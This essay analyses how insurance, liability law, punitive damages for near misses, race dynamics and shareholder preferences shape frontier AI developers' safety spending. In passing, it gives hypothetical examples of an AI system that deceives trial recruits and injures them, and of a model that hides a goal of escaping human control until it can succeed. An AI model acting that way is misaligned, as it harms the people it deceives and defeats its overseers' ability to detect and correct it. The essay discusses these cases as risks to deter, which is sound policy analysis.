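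Frontier developers already want more insurance than they can get. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy enough because insurers are "balking" at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits the companies face. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) says that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement was less than 0.1% of the company's market value after listing. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, and it discloses uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses.

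Insurers' retreat from AI coverage is not all bad for safety. A large developer without insurance bears its own losses, which avoids moral hazard. Its business customers may also find that their own policies no longer cover an AI model's mistakes, which gives them a reason to demand a safer model or a better contract. But the developer loses an outside party with money at stake who would inspect its work.

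### Trout's case for compulsory cover

Trout wants governments to create that outside party. He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market that could gain if the market grew. He says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not pay for it.

He argues that the details of the requirement matter more than whether there is one:

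| | A weak requirement | The one Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Which harms | Mostly small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | The insurer may exclude catastrophes | The insurer may not exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failure |
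| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only financially strong insurers, and none owned by a single developer |

The last row deals with captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. A developer that buys cover from its own captive only moves money within its corporate group, and nobody independent has examined its models.

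Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell $2 billion of this cover, so Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. If the developers fail to agree, the government could make existing insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

A single insurer for the whole industry would have reason to pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. For example, a $30 million project might lower expected claims by $10 million at each of five developers. Any one of them would lose $20 million by paying for it, but an insurer that covered all five would save $50 million and come out $20 million ahead. Trout cites evidence from Swiss housing insurance that monopoly insurers invest more in prevention.

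Trout also has a good answer to the objection that insurers can't price disasters without data. By the 1970s, American nuclear insurers estimated that serious reactor incidents would happen about once in 400 years of operation, which proved roughly right. The figure in the latest government report was once in 20,000. Developers can also stress-test an AI model far more cheaply than a reactor. But a test covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and Trout concedes that insurers have done very badly with risks they hadn't considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

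A mutual has its own conflict of interest, because the developers that own it would all like cheap cover and might agree to be lenient with one another. Trout expects peer pressure to make them stricter, since each member pays for the others' accidents. He accepts that a monopoly insurer could be harmful under negligence law, where courts usually judge a company by the standards of its industry. An insurer covering every developer could keep claims down by keeping those standards low, which is one reason he favours strict liability.

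The money at stake is also small for the largest companies. A sum of $2 billion is about 0.1% of Anthropic's market value, so if the requirement changed the company's behaviour, it would probably be more because of inspections and conditions than because of the premium.

Any such scheme depends on liability law, because a developer that does not have to compensate its victims has no liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance was unlikely to work without liability.

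### What happened with cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue that policymakers have tried this before, with cyber insurance, and failed. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow. The idea was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to clients who adopted them, much as fire insurers encourage sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve computer security.

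Insurers had little data on cyberattacks because companies hid most of them, and attackers kept changing their methods. An unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. Inspecting a large company's network properly was expensive, and clients disliked intrusive checks, so insurers sent questionnaires instead. A client could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if the encryption was poor. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on a client's revenue and industry.

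Consider two developers of the same size, one with a 1% chance of a $2 billion accident and the other a 3% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it might charge each $40 million. The careful one overpays by $20 million, and neither would save anything by becoming safer.

Insurers could also cut their costs without preventing any harm. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff write that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place during an attack, because the victims' lawyers might obtain the record. As a result, insurers lost the information they needed to find out which safeguards worked.

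Others read this history differently. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, says that cyber insurers do reduce premiums for good safeguards and have raised standards across industries. Trout replies that insurers have recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously and now agree on requiring a few basic defences. He adds that even a crude premium discourages companies from deploying risky products too widely, because it rises with the size of the business.

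He also points out that insurers have priced cyber risk well overall. In 2017, the year of the very costly NotPetya attack, claims came to only 32% of premiums. This shows that insurers can protect themselves, which Schwarcz and Wolff don't dispute, but it doesn't show whether the insurers' clients became safer.

Trout's proposal would remove one cause of the failure. Cyber insurers feared losing clients to a less demanding competitor, but a developer legally required to buy from a single insurer could not switch. That insurer would still lack data, however. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests from the start, and Trout agrees that transparency is needed. Insurers could use that information too, so governments have little reason to choose between the two proposals.

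### The nuclear precedent

Trout's favourite example is nuclear power. When private companies began building reactors in the 1950s, insurers would not cover the worst accident and the companies would not build without cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which now arranges compensation in layers:

| Cost of the accident | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The first $500 million | The insurers of the plant |
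| Roughly the next $16 billion | The owners of all the country's reactors, up to about $166 million per reactor |
| Anything more | Nobody automatically, though Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation |

The plant's own insurers pay the first layer. Reactor owners share the second, paying in instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor a year, and the owner at fault pays no more per reactor than the others. Liability therefore gives that owner very little extra reason to limit the damage once an accident has used up the first $500 million.

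Reactor owners still have strong reasons to be careful, since an accident can destroy a plant worth billions, and federal inspectors can shut one down. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of coverage, also employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout partly credits insurers for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. That is plausible, but one of the strictest regulators in American industry also oversaw the plants, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

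Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for AI events that cause, or could easily have caused, a catastrophe. The developer alone would be liable, even without proof of carelessness, up to a cap set by law. Making one company responsible lets insurers concentrate their limited capital on it. The cap makes cover affordable, and Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little harm to safety.

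The law professor Gabriel Weil objects to the limit, arguing in *Your AI Breaks It?* that capping liability makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators can write rules for nuclear reactors that make up for the missing incentive, because engineers know how to run a reactor safely. He thinks nobody can yet write equivalent rules for frontier AI, so developers need to bear the full risk.

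### Charging for near misses

Weil would start by treating frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which American law already imposes strict liability. One objection is that strict liability makes customers pay for insurance twice. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that they pay for a company's liability through higher prices, even though many already have insurance against injury. If the rule prevents only a few accidents, it could leave customers worse off. The objection is weaker for third parties, who don't buy the product.

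Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Weil proposes collecting the money before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk it revealed.

His example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people, and some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. The injuries are small enough to compensate, but they show that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal. The developer would pay for the injuries and for the risk that such a system might have done far worse.

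The $1 trillion developer from the earlier example has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. It could pay at most $1 trillion, so $4 trillion of the harm would go uncompensated, an expected $40 billion. Suppose that there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. A 1% chance of catastrophe then goes with ten expected near misses, and the court should charge $4 billion for each. In general, the award is

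$$\frac{H - V}{m}$$

where *H* is the harm from a catastrophe, *V* is the most the company could pay and *m* is the number of near misses per catastrophe.

Punitive damages for near misses would change the board's decision about the $8 billion safety programme, which would otherwise save shareholders only $5 billion. If the programme halves the number of near misses as well as the chance of catastrophe, it saves shareholders another $20 billion in punitive damages. Their total saving is then $25 billion, the same amount the programme saves society.

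The result depends heavily on *m*. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the award would have to be $400 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable amount if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only up to ten times that amount if there were ten.

Some dangers might come without warning. A model with the goal of escaping human control and an understanding of its situation could behave well until it had a chance to succeed. Weil accepts that the fear of liability probably wouldn't deter developers from taking such risks.

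Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers might also learn to prevent near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. His formula partly guards against this. If a developer cut the expected near misses from ten to five without making a catastrophe less likely, each award would double to $8 billion and the developer would save nothing. It could still escape the awards by eliminating near misses entirely or concealing them. Weil would also give more weight to accidents closely connected with the risk of catastrophe. For example, a kind of accident would count a fifth as much if the precautions that halved it reduced the chance of catastrophe by 10% instead of 50%.

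Courts would find this very difficult, because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, using what the developer knew or should have known when it released the model. Weil hopes that tests of models' abilities and behaviour will help. But if one expert testified that the chance was 1% and another that it was 0.01%, the award in the example could be $4 billion or $40 million, depending on which expert the jury believed.

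American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's actual losses will be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of harm, a $4 billion award would be 400 times that amount. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need new legislation, and perhaps a change in the Supreme Court's position.

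### Other ways to raise the stakes

A simpler rule would forbid a company to develop frontier models unless it held a minimum amount of assets. Like the bonds that Texas required of oil drillers, this would drive out companies with little to lose. It would also exclude a small developer with a good safety record, and it would not affect a company that already had enough assets. Trout opposes letting developers meet an insurance requirement by holding assets because nobody outside the company would have a reason to inspect it.

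Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as owners of nuclear reactors do. Five developers worth $1 trillion each could in principle cover the whole $5 trillion. The developer that ran the safety programme would still save only $5 billion, but so would each of the other four, so they would have good reason to demand the programme or even help pay for it.

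If all five developers split every loss equally, one that caused $500 billion of harm would pay only $100 billion, and would have less reason to be careful than it has now. The developer at fault should therefore pay until its money runs out, with the others covering only the remainder. Even then, a careful company could go bankrupt because of a careless rival, and a government might hesitate to enforce a rule that would ruin every frontier developer at once.

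*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure harms that no group of companies could cover and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Officials would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. In the example, the fee would be 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, and the safety programme would halve it.

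The $8 billion programme is a convenient way to compare these rules:

| Rule | What the programme saves the developer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $5 billion |
| Minimum assets of $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Compulsory insurance of $20 billion, accurately priced | $5.1 billion |
| Liability shared by five developers | $5 billion, plus $20 billion for the other four |
| Punitive damages, with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe | $25 billion |
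| Government fee equal to the expected harm | At least $25 billion |

Only the last two would make the developer pay for the programme without pressure from its rivals, and both require a court or an agency to estimate the probability of catastrophe. If experts' estimates ranged from 0.01% to 1%, the government fee could be from $500 million to $50 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67 billion a year, so the lower fee would be a minor expense, while the higher one would take about three-quarters of its revenue.

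## Does a longer time horizon bring catastrophic harm into the calculation?

Most of those rules would need a new law. Supporters of enlightened shareholder value hope that shareholders who look far enough ahead will want the safety spending anyway.

The $100 million programme from the earlier example saves a developer an expected $160 million. If that saving arrives in ten years, it is worth about $62 million today when investors discount it at 10% a year, and about $119 million when they discount it at 3%. The board should therefore reject the programme at the higher rate and approve it at the lower one.

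| Discount rate | Saving arrives in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $99 million | $62 million | $24 million |
| 5% | $125 million | $98 million | $60 million |
| 3% | $138 million | $119 million | $89 million |
| 1% | $152 million | $145 million | $131 million |

Patience can reverse a decision, but a long horizon does not automatically bring a low discount rate. A pension fund that won't need its money until 2060 can still invest it elsewhere in the meantime. If equally risky investments pay 7%, $100 million would grow to $197 million in ten years, so the fund would rather invest the money than spend it now to avoid a $160 million loss at the end of that period. A longer view corrects for managers who neglect the future because they expect to have left by then, but it gives them no reason to value the future more highly than investors do.

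A longer time horizon doesn't change who pays for the harm either. Even with no discounting, the $30 million search for rare faults saves the developer only $20 million, because outsiders bear the rest of the harm. And shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, however long they hold the shares.

A company is worth more to patient shareholders, because they discount future profits less. A developer that earns $50 billion a year forever is worth $500 billion at a discount rate of 10% and $1 trillion at 5%, so halving the rate doubles what shareholders have to lose. They would have $5 trillion at stake only at a rate of 1%.

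### How long does a lead last?

A lower discount rate also raises the value of beating a rival, which can give patient shareholders more reason to oppose a delay for safety testing. Suppose a developer expects to earn $20 billion a year while it leads the market and $5 billion a year if a rival overtakes it. Another year of testing would make a ruinous accident one percentage point less likely but losing the lead ten points more likely. If the lead is permanent, the delay saves an expected $0.2 billion a year and costs an expected $1.5 billion a year. The present value of the net loss is $13 billion at a 10% discount rate and $32.5 billion at 4%.

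If the developer could regain its lead after two years, the delay would cost between $2.6 billion and $2.8 billion at these rates. The lower risk of ruin would be worth $2 billion at 10% and $5 billion at 4%, so only patient shareholders, who use the lower rate, would wait. A lower rate therefore strengthens the case for safety when leads are short-lived, but it strengthens the case for speed when they last.

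Many people in the industry expect the lead to last. Trout argues that the industry's leaders sincerely believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence will come close to deciding humanity's future. The companies also need revenue soon. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

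### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a random skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team scores 1 if it wins with a working system and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the model's enmity parameter. If there is a disaster, every team scores 0. For companies, *e* can stand for the share of the prize that the losers miss.

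When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The two effects balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

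| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, losers miss the whole prize | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, losers miss the whole prize | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, losers miss half | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, losers miss half | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The danger here increases with more rivals, a more unequal prize, and more knowledge about skill. It falls as *μ* rises, because skill then decides the race and rivals gain little by skimping on safety.

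The model has no discount rate, but a longer horizon can enter through *e*. If the losers catch up in two years, they miss only a small share of thirty years' profits. If they never catch up, a longer horizon does not reduce the share they miss. The percentages are illustrative. The teams in the model choose their level of safety once, for a single race, whereas real developers release many AI models and can slow down between them.

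### Can rivals hold each other back?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms care only about those profits, yet they sometimes hold back because each knows that if it races, the other will too. A lower discount rate makes this restraint easier to sustain, which gives some support to the argument for longer time horizons.

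Restraint still requires a lot of danger. In the simplest version, the yearly risk of disaster, *λ*, is constant once the firms are ahead of safety. Starting level with safety, both firms earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing only if

$$\lambda > (1-g) \times k$$

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed and *k* is how fast profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 6% a year and safety advances at half speed, the risk has to exceed 3% a year. At 2% a year, which adds up to about an 18% chance of disaster over a decade, both firms prefer to race. The discount rate does not appear in this condition. It matters more when the danger grows as the firms pull further ahead, because patient owners give more weight to the later and more dangerous years.

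A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds that competition produces excessive risk even among patient firms. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. In one version of the model, halving the discount rate halves the speed at which firms must learn this, so patience can partly replace transparency. Patient firms also need less trust in each other, but they still need some. If each firm thinks its rival is very likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

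Information made the race more dangerous in the older model, but it usually helps here. The difference lies in what the firms learn. Knowing that a rival is close behind is a reason to cut corners, while seeing that it has stopped is a reason to stop too. (Even that can backfire at middling levels of trust, since each firm may wait for the other to go first.)

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors race no matter how large the potential catastrophe is, provided it would hit everyone and the winner gains a large advantage. A developer that expects its rival to run the same risk anyway gains little protection by holding back, and it gives up its chance at the advantage.

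### Safety research that rivals can use

Suppose a $60 million research project finds a better way to detect models that conceal their objectives, and this saves each of four developers $25 million. A developer that paid for the project alone would lose $35 million. If more patient shareholders valued each saving at $50 million, that developer would still lose $10 million, while the other three would gain $150 million between them.

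Trout expects this problem to be common in AI safety because ideas spread between companies more easily than equipment does. It should be worst for basic research, which costs a lot before anyone knows whether it will work. Refining an established technique, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, improves the company's own product fairly soon, but inventing a way to build AI with mathematical guarantees of safety might take years, and rivals could then copy it.

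Keeping safety research secret would let a company capture more of the benefit, but it would also leave rivals' models dangerous. A developer that fears a catastrophe from any frontier model should want its competitors to copy its safeguards, so some of the spillover benefits the company that paid for the research. This gives the company a reason to publish its results, but it may not be reason enough to fund the research.

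The best reply to these arguments is that safety and speed often go together. If a $50 million project makes a model reliable enough for banks to adopt it six months sooner, and those six months bring in $200 million of profit, the developer should fund it even in a fierce race. Trout accepts that competition probably produces plenty of work to stop models from inventing facts, since unreliable models are slow to win customers in finance. Such work avoids the tradeoff in the race models, where each added unit of safety reduces speed by one unit.

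He doubts that this extends to rare catastrophes, because preventing them gives a company no dependable advantage in sales. He cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous abilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted society to give safety research "more" or "much more" priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey is weaker evidence than the rushed tests, because researchers may favour more research of most kinds.

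### If everyone dies

If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue the developer, fine it or cancel a subscription. Shareholders would lose the company, as they would in a bankruptcy. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) points out that shareholders also presumably place no value on payments they will not be alive to receive. For the $1 trillion developer, cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point therefore adds $5 billion to the value of its shares, the same as an equal cut in the risk of ordinary ruin.

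But shareholders would die too, and most would pay a lot to avoid that. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). This implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, so cutting the risk by half a percentage point is worth $50,000 to each shareholder. Someone with $10,000 of the developer's shares would bear $80 of the cost of the $8 billion programme and get back $50 in share value. If she believed the programme would cut the risk of extinction by half a point, she should vote for it.

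If the developer has a million shareholders, the programme is worth $50 billion to them for the protection it gives their own lives, ten times what it adds to the value of their shares. But they make up only about one in 8,000 of the world's population, so a board that counted every shareholder's life in full would still leave out more than 99.9% of the deaths. A long horizon also adds little here, because most members of a pension fund have only a few decades left to live, even if the fund plans for the next century.

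The share price doesn't reflect even the risk of the shareholders' own deaths. An investor who fears the developer's models can sell her shares, but selling makes her no safer, so her fear of dying gives her no reason to accept a lower price. A board that watches the share price will therefore consider only the profits the company would lose in a catastrophe.

One company's restraint may also achieve little. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, the combined risk is 4.9%. Halving one developer's risk without slowing it down lowers the total to about 4.4%. But if that developer closes instead, and its researchers and customers move to the other four and raise their risk to 1.25% each, the total is still 4.9%. Shareholders who want to survive therefore have a much better reason to fund safeguards than to accept a delay that rivals will not match. Delay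 could still be worthwhile if rivals followed, or if the company that stopped was the most dangerous.

Some AI company leaders reason this way. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. When Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to make a slowdown possible. Fudenberg and Koh cite both these supporters and critics, who replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

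### Do markets price catastrophe?

If investors took extinction seriously, interest rates should show it. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be much richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, conclude that either prospect should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest version of the theory, the rate is roughly

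$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

where *ρ* is people's ordinary impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A 2% yearly chance of extinction should therefore add about two percentage points to the interest rate.

In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low, and inferred that either advanced AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet visible in interest rates (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)).

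Bond markets do seem to react to AI, but with lower yields rather than higher ones. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 release dates of major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around the 17 releases that coincided with a move to an earlier forecast date for general AI on a public forecasting site.

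In the simplest model, lower yields could mean that investors expected slower growth or thought extinction or unlimited plenty less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found that a lower chance of these extreme outcomes could not fully explain the change, because the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds moved relative to each other. Yields could also fall if AI enriched people who save a lot, or made government debt safer by improving public finances. In a more recent model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Bond yields are therefore a poor gauge of how likely investors think extinction is.

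Share prices are even harder to interpret. Investors may pay more for shares in AI companies when AI threatens their jobs, because the shares would pay off just when they lose wages. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models this effect and finds that a higher risk of extinction shrinks the premium, because nobody would be left to collect dividends. (AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen says that a different result in it is wrong as stated.) So a dangerous technology could raise its makers' share prices even if investors fully understood the danger.

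*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to test whether share returns reflect AI risk. Of the four kinds of risk news Shen could test, only misinformation reliably earned investors a higher return for bearing the risk, and peaks in misinformation news mostly coincided with news about AI policy. News about criminal misuse had no reliable effect. Shen could not test failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to loss of control, because they did not form a distinct enough theme in the coverage.

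If investors priced extinction risk more accurately, safety budgets could shrink. Suppose they became convinced of a 2% yearly risk of extinction and the interest rate rose from 4% to 6%. The present value of the $160 million saving ten years away would fall from $108 million to $89 million. The board would then refuse the $100 million programme it had been about to approve, because the programme would cost more than the saving was worth.

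### What society should spend

Jones asks how much a country should pay to reduce the risk from advanced AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large. Avoiding a 1% mortality risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces it.

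That last condition matters because spending that achieves nothing isn't justified at any level. Jones therefore builds a model that varies the assumptions and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

Jones's estimate puts no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without any special concern for the distant future. A developer's shareholders could use the same time horizon as Jones and still choose a far smaller budget, because they would leave out the harm to everyone else in the country, which Jones includes.

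## Would shareholders want more safety than share value justifies?

Shareholders may not want the companies they own to ignore harm to other people. Many give to charity, drive electric cars and pay extra for fair trade coffee. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, ask why such people would want their companies to behave differently. Someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution should want a company she owns to do the same. Hart and Zingales would therefore replace Jensen's single objective with shareholders' welfare, which includes their moral preferences as well as their money.

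Another argument is based only on shareholders' financial returns, but across all their investments. A fund that owns shares across the whole market loses money when one company damages the others, so it might want an AI developer to invest more in safety than the developer's own share price would justify.

### Harm that only the company can prevent

Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and let shareholders do good with the proceeds. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, because a company that donates to a hospital does nothing its shareholders couldn't do themselves. They disagree with him when the profit and the harm come from the same decision. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder who worries about shootings may achieve much more by getting Walmart to stop selling the magazines than by giving her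 share of the profit to a gun-control campaign.

Catastrophic AI harm fits this description well. Only the developer has the unreleased model and can decide when to release it. If the developer skips the search for rare faults, its shareholders are $10 million better off, but they can't use that money to search a model they don't have. They also couldn't undo a pandemic afterwards. A university, however, could do some safety research just as well, and shareholders could pay for it directly, so the argument is stronger for testing, security and delay than for research grants.

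In Hart and Zingales's model, a shareholder votes for the less harmful option if

$$\lambda > \frac{\pi_{dirty} - \pi_{clean}}{d}$$

The top of the fraction is the profit the company gives up, *d* is the harm it prevents, and *λ* is the weight she puts on a dollar of other people's losses compared with a dollar of her own. (This *λ* is a personal preference between 0 and 1, unlike the cost of an accident in Jensen's tradeoff.)

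The search reduces profit by $10 million. If it saves outsiders an expected $20 million, she votes for it only if her *λ* is above 50%. If it saves them an expected $2 billion, a *λ* of just over 0.5% is enough. Unlike under Jensen's rule, the size of the harm to outsiders matters here, so shareholders need less altruism to want protection against a worse possible disaster.

Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. An investor might pay full price for shares in a polluter and then vote to clean it up, so the share price would not reflect her moral preferences. If she sold in protest, her shares would probably go to someone who cared less. Hart and Zingales therefore want investors to keep their shares and vote on broad questions of policy, perhaps through funds that promise to vote a certain way. They have less faith in mission statements,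 and in 2017 they doubted that the benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's, would work.

In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) use DuPont's choice in 1984 as an example of a decision that shareholders could have made. Even if the $19 million incinerator had prevented only half of the $369 million of harm to DuPont's neighbours, a shareholder with a *λ* of just over 10% would have voted to build it. But shareholders can't vote on pollution they don't know about. An AI developer's shareholders would similarly depend on managers to tell them the test results.

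Competition complicates the shareholder vote because if a careful company loses its customers to a careless rival, the harm may happen anyway and could be greater. Hart and Zingales raise this problem but don't resolve it, which is a serious gap in applying their argument to frontier AI.

### When the fund owns the victims too

The board of the $1 trillion developer refused to spend $8 billion to halve a 1% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, because doing so would save its shareholders only $5 billion. Suppose that $1 trillion of the harm would fall on other listed companies, and that a fund owns 5% of the developer and 5% of every other listed company.

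| | All shareholders | The fund's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | −$8 billion | −$400 million |
| Expected loss avoided at the developer | +$5 billion | +$250 million |
| Expected loss avoided at other listed companies | +$5 billion | +$250 million |
| Total | +$2 billion | +$100 million |

The fund should want the programme, but a founder who owned 5% of the developer and nothing else would lose $150 million from it. The fund's incentive is also not capped at the developer's value, because its losses keep growing as the damage to other companies grows.

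But the fund's support depends on who bears the harm. The programme is worth its cost to the fund only if at least $600 billion of the harm, or 12%, falls on other listed companies. If those companies would lose only $500 billion, the fund would oppose the programme even though it saves society an expected $25 billion, because the fund's calculation leaves out losses to households, governments and private businesses. The fund would also vote against the programme if it held 5% of the developer but only 1% of the other listed companies, because it would then lose $100 million.

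### How much would either approach change?

In *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance*, the legal scholars Bartlett and Bubb say they think neither idea would make companies much more responsible. One of their examples is a lawsuit that accused Texaco of dumping toxic waste from oil drilling in Ecuador to save between $500,000 and $1 million per well. The alleged victims were local residents, farmers and fishermen. Almost none of their losses would have shown up in the value of an index fund, and the same would be true if criminals used an AI model to rob pensioners.

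Some disasters even bring business to the fund's other companies. A proposed $119 billion seawall for New York would be a cost of climate change to society, but the companies that built it would profit. A major cyberattack would presumably be good for listed security firms.

The legal scholar Madison Condon estimated that if BlackRock, the giant asset manager, pushed Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions, it would lose $6.5 billion on its shares in the two companies but avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage to its portfolio. Bartlett and Bubb point out that she calculated BlackRock's share of the benefit by comparing its assets with the world's annual income, when she should have used the world's financial assets. With that correction, the benefit drops to about $5.5 billion and BlackRock loses money overall. If the argument is weak even for climate change, which affects nearly every business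 on earth, it will be weaker for most other harms.

The argument may be stronger for an AI catastrophe than for climate change in one respect. Much of the damage from climate change will arrive so late that investors barely count it. At the 12% discount rate that Bartlett and Bubb say managers typically use, a $1 trillion loss in the year 2200 is worth less than $2,000 today. Losses from an AI catastrophe within the next ten years would count for far more.

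Bartlett and Bubb also warn that a fund that owns shares in every company in an industry would profit if those companies stopped competing on price. They regard this as a serious danger to customers, although researchers disagree about whether shared ownership has reduced competition. In frontier AI, shared ownership could also have a benefit, because it gives shareholders less reason to want a race. A fund with equal stakes in two developers gains nothing if one takes profit from the other by releasing a model early. But the fund would still gain if the two developers agreed to charge customers more.

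Moral preferences have other weaknesses. Shareholders rarely meet the people their companies harm, and nobody blames them personally, especially if they invest through a fund. Hart and Zingales assume that an environmentalist would own shares in a coal company without concern until someone asked her to vote. Bartlett and Bubb cite evidence that people who support socially responsible proposals are less likely to own fossil-fuel producers. As a result, investors who care less about the harm hold more of the votes at the most harmful companies.

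Altruistic shareholders can also disagree. One might want to delay a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, while another wants it released quickly because it could help find new medicines. Bartlett and Bubb argue that where shareholders broadly agree, the law has usually dealt with the problem already. This seems too optimistic for frontier AI, because the laws are new and American fines are tiny.

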